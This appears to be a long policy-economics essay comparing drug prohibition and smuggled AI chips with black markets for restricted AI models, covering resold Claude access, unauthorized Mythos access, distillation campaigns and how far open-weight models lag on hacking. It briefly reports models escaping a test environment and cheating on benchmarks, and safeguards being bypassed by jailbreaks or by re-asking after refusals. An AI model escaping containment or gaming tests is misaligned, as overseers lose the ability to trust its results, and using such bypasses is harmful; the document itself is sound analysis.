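It is hard to say how much banning drugs raises their prices, because nobody knows what they would cost if they were legal. *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* (Miron, 2003) estimates the increase in two ways.

Miron first compared drugs with legal goods made from crops. Cocaine on an American street cost 262 times as much as the coca leaf in it cost on a Peruvian farm, and heroin cost about 844 times as much as its opium. Some legal goods also had large markups. An espresso in Boston cost 126 to 148 times as much as its coffee beans, and a beer in a bar cost 556 times as much as its barley, though ground coffee from a supermarket cost only about three times as much as its beans. The ban made cocaine about 80 times as expensive if legal cocaine would have the same markup as supermarket coffee, but only doubled its price if the markup would match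 that of espresso. Miron leans towards the espresso comparison because users buy street drugs in small, processed portions.

The second method compared street cocaine with legal cocaine, which American doctors use as a local anaesthetic. The two cost roughly the same, but a single company made all the bulk cocaine sold legally in the United States, and European manufacturers charged only 13 to 22 per cent as much. After removing that monopoly markup, Miron found that street cocaine cost about four times what it would in a competitive legal market. Similar steps gave a ratio of 19 for heroin.

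Miron concludes that prohibition raised the price of cocaine to two to four times what it would be in a legal market, and the price of heroin to six to 19 times. Earlier research had suggested 10 to 40 times for cocaine and hundreds of times for heroin. Miron's estimates depend on guesses about what a legal market would look like, but even the lowest implies that prohibition doubled the price of cocaine.

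Prohibition raises prices less than people had assumed, partly because illegal sellers avoid the costs of taxes, safety rules and advertising, which Miron estimates make up about half the price of legal goods. A stolen model similarly lets its user avoid the developer's checks, so some people would want one even if they could buy a legal account.

### What tougher enforcement added

A cocaine seller's risk of going to prison was probably more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much. This seems to contradict the theory that sellers charge more when they face more risk. Caulkins and Reuter still think the theory holds on average in the long run, but they conclude that a ban with modest enforcement achieves most of the possible effect on price. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the few available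 studies and found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure pushes prices up further, though they say all the studies have serious problems. In an appraisal of Reuter's work, Aziani (2026) also notes that lighter enforcement can deliver many of the intended benefits of prohibition.

If models follow the same pattern, ending public sales of a model would affect its black-market price more than any later tightening of the rules for vetted users. Caulkins and Reuter also think enforcement is better at stopping a mass market from forming than at shrinking an existing one.

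In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Pollack notes in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* that direct evidence about such measures is rare. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among arrestees fell by 55 per cent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

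If sales fell by the same proportion as use among people under arrest, sellers' total income rose by about a third, since 3 × 0.45 = 1.35. That would fit the view that demand for drugs is inelastic. This calculation is rough because the number of users doesn't show how much they buy, and use may not have been lowest when the price was highest.

The price returned to its old level within four months, and the other measures were close to theirs within eighteen. The study, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, attributed even this temporary effect to a "highly concentrated input supply market". Dobkin and Nicosia doubted that the government could do the same with cocaine or heroin, which have many sources.

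### Scarcity and the fight for income

*Scarcity without Leviathan*, by Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo, examines what criminals do when scarcity makes a market more valuable. Mexico produces no cocaine, so its cartels buy it in South America and smuggle it into the United States. In 2006 Colombia's government began to focus on seizing shipments and destroying laboratories. Seizures rose from 127 tonnes in 2006 to 203 tonnes in 2009, and the supply of Colombian cocaine fell from 522 to 200 tonnes, according to the economists' summary for the Cato Institute.

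The economists compared seizures in Colombia with killings in Mexico month by month from December 2006 to December 2010. Mexico started its own war on drugs in 2006, so a comparison of whole years could confuse the effects of the two policies. Monthly changes in Colombian seizures had little to do with events in Mexico, and they assumed that the seizures affected Mexico only by making cocaine scarce.

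A 1 per cent increase in monthly seizures raised Mexico's homicide rate by 0.06 to 0.09 per cent, and by more near the American border. Violence rose in places where at least two cartels could fight each other. Under some further assumptions, the fall in supply explains 10 to 14 per cent of the rise in Mexico's homicide rate between 2006 and 2009.

The economists explain the killings by arguing that scarcity increased the cartels' income and so gave them more to fight over, but the killings are only indirect evidence that income rose. The American street price rose from about $135 to $185 per pure gram between 2006 and 2009. If 62 per cent less Colombian cocaine sold at a 37 per cent higher price, it would have brought in only about half as much money. Peruvian and Bolivian supplies may have filled some of the gap, and street prices are a poor measure of what cartels earn. The monthly results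 are more convincing than these totals. *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick, 2020) also argues, using a theoretical model, that seizing illegal goods can increase traffickers' profits and that higher profits lead to more violence.

### Smuggled AI chips

A closer comparison with AI models is the trade in the chips that run them. The United States bars companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to Chinese buyers without a licence, which it rarely grants. American companies can buy the same chips freely, so a smuggler has to divert legal goods across a border, which is similar to reselling a vetted user's login to an AI model.

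*Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the trade in these chips at billions of dollars. American prosecutors accused two people arrested in August 2025 of smuggling chips worth tens of millions. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), an investigation across Asia, found repair shops that salvage parts from broken banned chips and middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers. The trade breaks American law but is legal inside China.

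Black-market prices rose steeply in 2026. *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (TechNews, 2026) gives prices for Nvidia's DGX B300, an AI server, from a Financial Times report based on interviews with Chinese dealers. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives a later figure.

| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Compared with the American price |
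|---|---|---|
| About December 2025 | 4 million yuan, or about $0.6 million | Roughly the same |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan, or over $1.1 million | About twice |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | Five to six times |

The November markup implies an American price of about $0.6 million to $0.7 million. Applying that price to the two earlier dates gives only a rough comparison, because American prices may have changed and the servers may not have been identical. The November figure is also the highest price, not a typical one.

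Much of this markup is probably a scarcity premium, because smugglers' costs can't easily explain it. If a smuggler pays $0.6 million for a server and loses one in three on the way, each server that arrives costs $0.9 million. At the top price, that leaves $2.5 million for bribes, middlemen, the risk of prison in the US and profit. Dealers inside China break no Chinese law, so they have little legal risk to charge for.

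Enforcement seems to have had a much larger effect on chip prices than on cocaine prices. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, links the jump in June to action against smugglers and a customs freeze. But Chinese demand was also strong, and we can't separate the two causes from prices alone. Methamphetamine returned to its old price within four months, after criminals found new supplies. Criminals can't make Nvidia's chips, and B300 servers cost far more five months after the June reports than they had at the time.

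Prices rose despite the substitutes available. Chinese buyers adapted gaming chips and bid up five-year-old Nvidia A100 servers, which tripled in price to as much as $82,000. Chinese companies such as Huawei also make AI chips, which should limit what buyers will pay smugglers, but the size of the markup suggests that buyers couldn't get enough of these chips or didn't think them good enough. Whether smugglers earned more depends on how many servers they sold. If the price doubled, their revenue rose unless the number sold fell by half or more.

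### Stolen logins behave like drugs and chips

Like a shipment of drugs, a stolen login gets used up. The developer closes the account, and the seller has to find another and risk getting caught again. If a developer shut down one stolen login in three before the buyer could use it, sellers would need 1.5 logins for every one that worked, just as dealers have to ship extra drugs to make up for seizures. Anthropic replaces its keys weekly, which has a similar effect, and buyers will probably end up paying for it.

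However, developers can log every account, while the police see only a small part of the drug trade. So the finding that tougher enforcement adds little to drug prices may not hold for stolen logins, and a developer that watches closely could make stolen access expensive and unreliable. Some buyers would then give up, particularly those who could make do with an open-weight model. The remaining sellers would be the ones best at hiding. Becker and colleagues note that when the United States banned alcohol, most legal brewers and distillers left the trade, and people more skilled at evading or bribing the police replaced them.

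The chip markup suggests that restricting access could strongly tempt legitimate users to resell it. If outsiders would pay five times the official price, a vetted user could keep four-fifths of the resale revenue as profit. But this income might not last long, because a model's developer can still monitor a resold login, whereas a chip maker can't monitor a smuggled server.

A shortage of stolen logins would probably be brief too. The methamphetamine operation worked because few companies supplied the chemicals, and even then the market recovered within months. Thousands of people may have accounts with some access to a restricted model, and a thief needs only one account.

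### Stolen weights can be copied

Drug users consume what they buy, so dealers have to keep restocking and charging for the risk of each new sale. Someone who steals a model's weights takes the risk of breaking in once and can then make as many copies as they like. Suppose a thief wants $5 million to make up for the risk of the theft. A single buyer would have to pay all of it, but a thousand customers buying access to a stolen copy would pay $5,000 each. A longer prison sentence might double the amount the thief wants, but $10,000 per customer would still be small for a ransomware gang.

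Caulkins and Reuter explain that most of the price of cocaine builds up near the end of the supply chain because retail dealers spread their risks over far fewer grams than smugglers do. With stolen model weights, the main risk would come at the start, in the theft itself. A thief who then sold access would still have to pay for computers and would run some risk with each customer, any of whom might be an undercover agent.

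Copying can also make police seizures less effective. When police seize cocaine, it leaves the market, but seizing a server removes stolen model weights only if the thief kept no other copy.

The rule about demand also changes if only one thief has the weights. A single seller facing inelastic demand could always earn more by raising the price, because revenue would rise while the cost of serving customers fell, so the seller keeps raising it until demand becomes elastic. Becker and colleagues use this to argue that no monopolist controls the drug trade, where demand appears to be inelastic. Higher costs would reduce the revenue of a lone seller of access to stolen weights, so enforcement would not increase criminal income as it may in the drug trade. It could do so only once several sellers had copies and were already undercutting one another.

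The Mexican study is also a weaker guide to model weights than to drugs. Cartels fight over routes because one cartel's control shuts out another. Two groups of hackers can both steal the same weights, though each would rather be the only one with them. A more valuable model might lead both to spend more on stealing it, but they have less reason than cartels to fight each other.

A frontier model usually has only one producer. Unlike a cocaine grower, that developer can choose to end the scarcity by putting the full model on sale, and a rival with an equal model can do the same. If no rival had an equal model, stolen weights could therefore keep a high price for longer than methamphetamine did in 1995. If somebody published an equal model, they could lose most of that price almost immediately.

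### When the excluded buyer is a state

According to *Limited Rationality and Supply Reduction* (2003), Reuter and Kleiman's argument assumes that people sell drugs mainly to make money, so it doesn't cover a state that steals a model for its own use.

Becker and colleagues count the punishment that drug users risk as part of the price they pay. A government that buys a stolen model faces no such risk from its own police, and in the chip trade even private Chinese buyers face none at home. A government is also unlikely to be put off by a price that would stop a criminal gang, so its demand is probably the least elastic of any buyer's, and tighter restriction would raise the amount it was willing to pay more than it reduced the number of buyers.

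The chip markup gives some idea of how much excluded buyers will pay, though the customers may mostly be companies. Some were apparently ready to pay more than $2.5 million above the American price for a single server. But the server would be useful for years, and they could expect to wait a long time for a Chinese equivalent. A state deciding what to pay for stolen weights would have to consider how soon it could download an equally good model.

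## What the black market in AI access shows

Drugs and chips are only analogies for AI models, but the models themselves are also sold on a black market. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so Chinese customers are in much the same position as people who fail the vetting for a restricted model. They usually pay about a tenth of the official price. If exclusion alone pushed up prices, they would pay more than the official price.

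### Transfer stations

Many people in China reach American models through transfer stations, grey-market services that forward requests to the developer from a server abroad and send back the answers. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, investigated the trade for the newsletter ChinaTalk in May and chose Claude as the main example because Anthropic blocks China more strictly than its rivals do. In September 2025 Anthropic cut off any company in which firms from unsupported regions such as China hold more than half the shares. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. Even so, Qian found that a dollar's worth of Claude tokens usually sold for one yuan, or about 14 cents.

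Matt Lenhard surveyed the same market in July, in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, and found one package that sold $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. (Lenhard's article gives the price as 13 cents on the dollar, but the 0.13 is in yuan, so the true price is under two cents.) The ten busiest stations he tracked together drew 3.6 million visits a month. Customers could compare prices on dedicated sites, and one directory of stations held a daily lottery for API keys. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post of the same title, noted that the survey's main source was a single Chinese forum thread.

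Nobody has a good figure for the size of the trade. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building who counted six Claude resellers among its roughly 30 tenants. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) repeats a South Korean newspaper's claim that China has tens of thousands of such businesses, which is third-hand and hard to check. Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that resellers were still advertising openly in late November.

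Most buyers seem to be ordinary users. Qian lists professors, students, tech workers, hobbyists and companies that route internal work through a station, and IANS reports that Chinese engineers prefer Claude to domestic models for writing code. Academics elsewhere use similar services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of AI models that researchers had used in 187 academic papers.

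These buyers have even cheaper legal alternatives. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a million output tokens officially cost $50 for Claude Fable 5 and $3.48 for V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If a transfer station sold Fable at the usual one yuan per dollar of the official price, a million output tokens would cost about $7, twice DeepSeek's price. Anyone who pays that must think the American model is worth the difference. That premium is closer to V, a thief's advantage over the best lawful substitute, than the discount from Anthropic's price is.

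### Why a blocked product sells at a discount

Resellers can charge so little because they pay far less than the official price for what they sell, and sometimes nothing.

Some of the resold access comes from free credit. Anthropic gives new API accounts $5, and in July 2026 Amazon was giving new cloud customers $100 that they could spend on AI models. Resellers collect these credits in bulk. Okta, which makes login software, looked at one service that described this practice on its website and charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. Start-up credits are much larger, up to $350,000 from Google and $100,000 from Anthropic, and a second service said it used those.

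Subscriptions are another cheap source. Anthropic's most expensive personal plan costs a flat $200 a month, and heavy users get far more than $200 worth of tokens. If the plan yields $2,000 worth, a reseller who divides it among several customers pays 10 cents for each dollar's worth and can profit by charging 14 cents.

Other accounts are stolen. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* deals mainly with fake sign-ups, while its companion article, *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), covers theft. It describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for usage he had not authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million. Kirk's team also examined data that criminals had taken from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It included thousands of working login sessions for technology and AI companies. *« Merci, Anthropic, vraiment »* (Baba Aissa, 2026)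 describes a user who learned that his account was supplying the resale market when Anthropic logged him out and emailed him.

Customers may also get a worse model than they paid for, because a station can pass a request to a cheaper model and label the answer as coming from the expensive one. Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services in depth and found evidence of this in some of them. Qian notes that Google's official Gemini 2.5 scored 83.82 per cent on a set of medical questions, while a reseller's "Gemini 2.5" scored 37 per cent. Part of the discount therefore comes from substituting a cheaper model.

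Finally, the reseller sees everything that passes through its server and could sell it. A programmer's long exchanges with Claude are good training data for another model. Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit came from these records, but Qian could not verify that resellers sell them systematically. Lawfare lists such sales among the reasons for the low prices, without Qian's caveat.

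With so many sellers and cheap sources, competition keeps the price near the cost of supply. A customer might pay double the official price, but another station would undercut any seller who charged that much. The low price therefore shows that stolen and misused accounts are easy to get, but buyers might still pay a premium if access were scarce.

A better test of the premium compares buyers whom Anthropic blocks with buyers it doesn't. Okta found discounts of 70 to 90 per cent in a market that includes English-language services, whose customers can often buy Claude legally. Qian gives the same range for China, where Anthropic blocks access. These figures show no premium from the block, but the range is wide enough to hide one, since a dollar's worth of tokens could cost anywhere from 10 to 30 cents. Okta also read Qian's article and may have taken the figure from it.

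Smuggled chips sell for five to six times the American price, and they differ from resold AI access mostly in supply. A smuggler has to pay close to Nvidia's price for each server, while a reseller of AI access can open another trial account.

That makes a restricted model more like a chip. Anthropic gives the public no trial credit for Mythos and sells no flat-rate plan that includes it, so real access can come only from a vetted user or someone who has hijacked a vetted user's account. But restriction doesn't stop a seller from passing off another model as Mythos.

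### The group that got into Mythos

The one confirmed case of outsiders using a restricted model did not involve a market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, first reported that a group on the chat service Discord had got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's access and some well-informed guessing. A handful of users had got in on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen.

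Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The group of outsiders still had access when Bloomberg's story appeared, so restriction did not delay them by even a day.

Bloomberg reported that the members just wanted to try a new model. Nobody has reported that they sold access, though on the day of the announcement they may have been the only people with Mythos to sell. Selling would have made them easier to catch, because each customer would have added traffic that Anthropic could see and been one more person who might talk. The case is good evidence that restriction can attract people who like having what others can't get, but it doesn't show what a buyer would pay.

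There may have been a second, more serious case. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in June that the American government had imposed its export controls partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. The report relied on one unnamed source, and it was unclear which group this was, how it got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the controls.

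Fortune (2026) summarised the same outlet's reporting differently, saying that officials suspected the group of using the jailbreak Amazon had found for Fable 5. Anyone outside China could buy Fable 5 at the time. If Fortune's version is right, the group bypassed the safeguards on a model on general sale and stole nothing restricted. The two versions support opposite conclusions about restriction, and the public evidence doesn't show which is right.

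### Mythos at 175 yuan

Also in June, according to reports based on social media posts, Chinese resellers were offering a Mythos model at 175 yuan per million input tokens. If the offer was real, this is the only known black-market price for a restricted model.

Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. Approved participants would pay this after using up their free credit. At seven yuan to the dollar, $25 is 175 yuan, so the resellers were asking the official price. The table compares this with what other grey-market sellers charged for $25 worth of Claude tokens.

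| Offer | Price of $25 worth of tokens | Share of the official price |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos model, reported in June 2026 | 175 yuan | About 100% |
| Usual transfer-station rate (Qian) | 25 yuan | About 14% |
| Service built on free credit (Okta) | 9 to 26 yuan | 5 to 15% |
| One package in Lenhard's survey | About 3 yuan | Under 2% |

The resellers were therefore charging seven times as much for Mythos as the usual rate for ordinary Claude models. That could be a scarcity premium, and it is more than twice the threefold premium that Toropov asked for an exclusive exploit.

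The figure depends on which model the resellers meant. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June at $50 per million output tokens, the same price as Fable 5 and two-fifths that of Mythos Preview. If Anthropic cut the input price in the same proportion, to $10, the resellers were asking two and a half times the official price for Mythos 5 and more than 17 times the usual grey-market rate.

There are good reasons to doubt that the sellers had either model. Few people in China could have known how Mythos was supposed to answer, so buyers had almost nothing to compare the product with. Fable 5 would have made a very good fake because it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and a customer would have noticed the difference only when asking for help with hacking. Sellers in this trade often cheat even when buyers can check what they are getting. One seller whom Okta contacted about access to an AI video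 service charged $40 for an account and falsely promised that it would turn into a paid membership. A well-known criminal forum had already banned the seller for defrauding customers.

No customer had access to Mythos 5 from 12 to 26 June, during the export controls, so resellers who offered it then were selling something else, unless they had stolen the weights. The price of 175 yuan is also exactly Anthropic's $25 list price converted at 7 yuan to the dollar. Perhaps a swindler copied it from the public announcement, in which case it is not evidence of demand.

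Even if the offer was real, a vetted user who paid Anthropic's bill would make nothing by reselling Mythos Preview at 175 yuan. Reselling would be profitable only if someone else, such as an employer, had paid for the tokens, or if they came from the free credit that Anthropic gave its first partners. Counting input tokens alone, an insider would then have to resell 6.4 billion of them to make $160,000, about what Operation Zero paid Williams for each of his exploits. Traffic on that scale would show up in the developer's logs. An insider who wanted money would do better to use the model to find one good flaw and sell it.

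By the break-even rule, a sevenfold premium would still make stealing logins more attractive unless restriction cut the chance of getting one to less than a seventh of what it was. For thieves who gather whatever they find on infected computers, as in the data Kirk examined, restriction surely cuts the chance by more than that, because so few people have a Mythos account. A thief who targets the staff of one of Anthropic's partners has better odds. Restriction therefore probably shifts effort from careless users in general to a short list of companies. Lenhard expects a similar shift in the ordinary trade as developers check identities more strictly, with abuse moving from the developers to the applications that other companies build on their models.

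### Copying models on general sale

Distillation is by far the best-documented form of theft, and its targets have been models that anyone outside the blocked countries could buy access to. Just Security recounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed attempts to copy their models in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer might reach in a few weeks.

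Copying is cheap as well as hard to spot. At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million answers would total 32 billion tokens, which would cost $1.6 million at Fable 5's official price and about $230,000 at the usual transfer-station rate. DeepSeek has said that training one of its models cost $5.6 million, but American agencies call that figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got by copying.

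That criticism comes from the September joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on Chinese distillation campaigns. Unlike the companies' own disclosures, the advisory links particular American models to particular Chinese ones. The agencies say DeepSeek used answers from a dozen or so models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, to train R1 and V3. Moonshot used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and "significant Claude Fable 5 data" for Kimi K3. MiniMax copied from Claude and Gemini to improve its M2 model and had Claude write code for the company.

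The agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Their claim about Fable 5 is consistent with the dates, but it implies that Moonshot worked quickly. Because of the export controls, customers had been able to use Fable 5 for little more than ten weeks when the agencies published their advisory on 8 September.

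The agencies name no Mythos model in their lists for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax or StepFun. This fits the view that restricting access to a model protects it from copying. After the June expansion, Project Glasswing had about 200 member organisations, so a copyist would need to send an average of 80,000 exchanges through each to reach 16 million. A company scanning a large program might well send that many, so volume alone might not reveal the copying. But Anthropic knows who the members are and can ask them about their use, whereas it did not know who was behind the 24,000 ordinary accounts.

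The absence of Mythos from the lists is still weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic had been restricting models for only five months, and the government might prefer not to announce that a Chinese company had copied one. Most importantly, Moonshot had little need for Mythos if it wanted general ability. The agencies say it was after software engineering, mathematics and training techniques, and Fable 5 gave it the same underlying model for the price of an account.

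Anthropic's classifiers made it hard for Moonshot to get answers about hacking from Fable 5. How much that protected depends on how much hacking ability comes with general coding ability, and Lambert suspects most of it does. If Lambert is right, a restricted tier on top of a model on general sale does little to prevent copying, because a copyist who collects the coding skill also gets much of the hacking skill. Only withholding the whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview from April to June, would keep copyists away from both.

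Withholding the whole model loses sales and also prevents copying, so a government that badly wants the model has more reason to steal the weights. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes copying as one of the ways Chinese developers make up for their shortage of computing power, alongside chip smuggling. Each month that copying takes off the open-model lag also shortens by a month the period in which stolen weights are worth having. In the earlier invented example, losing three of the six months halved the value of the theft.

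Selling a model widely therefore probably leads to more distillation and makes its weights less worth stealing. That is a bad trade-off for a developer worried about attackers in general, because the weights might never have been stolen, while the distillation has already happened, and anyone who publishes a distilled model makes its capabilities available to everyone.

Transfer stations make it harder for a developer to sell access widely while keeping copyists out. The agencies name them as one of the routes that Chinese companies use. Qian objects that the White House and Anthropic are wrong to see the stations as something Chinese laboratories set up for copying, when most of the customers just want a cheap coding assistant. The developer therefore receives a copyist's questions mixed with those of thousands of students and engineers. Some copying may not even require asking questions,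 because collections of answers from Claude Opus 4.6, of unclear origin, circulate on the open web.

The agencies suggest a way to reduce the payoff without taking the model off sale. They recommend that developers watch for unusual accounts, share what they learn, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copyists so that the copy comes out worse. Altering answers works only if the copyist doesn't notice, and the advisory also describes Chinese companies running quality checks to detect it. Developers would also sometimes suspect the wrong customer, and an honest programmer would then pay full price for deliberately worsened answers.

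## How close open-weight models are

Some of the Chinese companies accused of copying American models also publish the weights of their own. Once one of them publishes a model as good as a stolen one, nobody needs the stolen one. A gang that expects this to happen in five months, and expects the newest model to earn it an extra $100,000 a month until then, should pay no more than $500,000 for that model, however much the developer spent on training. The open-model lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an equally capable open-weight model. This lag limits V, the value of the stolen model, whether the closed model is restricted or on general sale.

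### What the British institute measured

The most detailed public measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws, reverse-engineering programs and breaking cryptography. Eighteen tasks required only a technical background, 25 one to three years of security experience, 19 three to ten years, and eight more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then looked for closed models with about the same success rate and counted the months between the release dates.

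GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar hacking ability.

AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models of its day. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now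 match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 got furthest and nearly finished the attack.

AISI concluded that the best open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

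The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full network run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run, though this helps little if the model gets stuck at the same step each time. Safeguards were only a minor obstacle, since V4-Pro refused tasks occasionally and the testers just asked again.

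The study found that GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April, which limits what the result implies for theft. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI said its result did not predict whether open models would repeat them. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task the best models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55 per cent as long as the leader's, and a model seven months behind about 36 per cent. The April models exceeded that trend, so for a while the gap was wider than the number of months suggests.

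### Catching up with Mythos

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, did not make a similar jump. In a joint test by the two governments' institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against GLM-5.2's 24 per cent. ExploitBench is a set of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It gives credit for partial progress, and K3 never reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In "The Last Ones", K3 got to step 17 on average and the American models to step 28.5.

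The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models, so their results show what someone who had stolen the weights could do. That is the right comparison for a thief who could use K3 for free instead of stealing.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. In the company's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it was level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5 per cent against 83.8) but well behind at building exploits (54.4 per cent against 78.0). Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

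Anthropic researchers compared GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview and concluded that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside the group of companies that restrict them (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and gains if people think open release is dangerous, but it is also conceding that a free model has caught up with the one it withheld in April. Z.ai planned to publish the weights two weeks after the announcement, so the lag was about five months. In April, Lambert had guessed 6 to 18 months.

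Moonshot followed on 23 October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it had tried to make worse at hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, explains that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want to push the limits of what free models can do. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. K3 had solved a third of the tasks three months earlier, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. An attacker could also download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 per cent on the same test.

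The table collects the estimates of the lag.

| Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | AISI's 70 tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | AISI's 70 tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | AISI's simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Building exploits | About 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | Epoch AI's index of several hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |

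The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. The institute's October newsletter (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*) compares "today's" best open model with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from October gives March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview, so the two estimates for GLM-5.3 may differ mostly because they start counting from different dates. The gap grows by a month every month until a better open model comes out. The shorter figure is the one that matters to a thief, because it measures the time until an equal open model appears.

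All these estimates depend on the choice of test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring every generation of models on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was written. Cheating can also inflate scores. K3 escaped from a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online, and GLM-5.3 cheated to get some answers right when the security firm Irregular tested it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Scores published by the open models' own developers may therefore make the lag look shorter than it is.

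### The lag in dollars

The table repeats the earlier invented example with different lags. The thief has a 5 per cent chance of stealing a model worth $2 million a month if it is on general sale, or a 4 per cent chance of stealing one worth $3 million a month if access is restricted. Each attempt costs $0.4 million.

| Lag | V, general sale | V, restricted | Expected gain, general sale | Expected gain, restricted | What restriction adds |
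|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $8m | $12m | $0 | $0.08m | $0.08m |
| 7 months | $14m | $21m | $0.30m | $0.44m | $0.14m |
| 12 months | $24m | $36m | $0.80m | $1.04m | $0.24m |

A shorter lag reduces the payoff from theft under both policies. If the lag is the same under both, it also shrinks the difference between them in proportion, here from $0.24 million at 12 months to $0.08 million at four. It can't change which policy makes theft more attractive, because it multiplies V on both sides and cancels out of the break-even rule. A small difference can still matter to a thief who is close to giving up. At four months, the thief only breaks even under general sale but makes a small profit under restriction.

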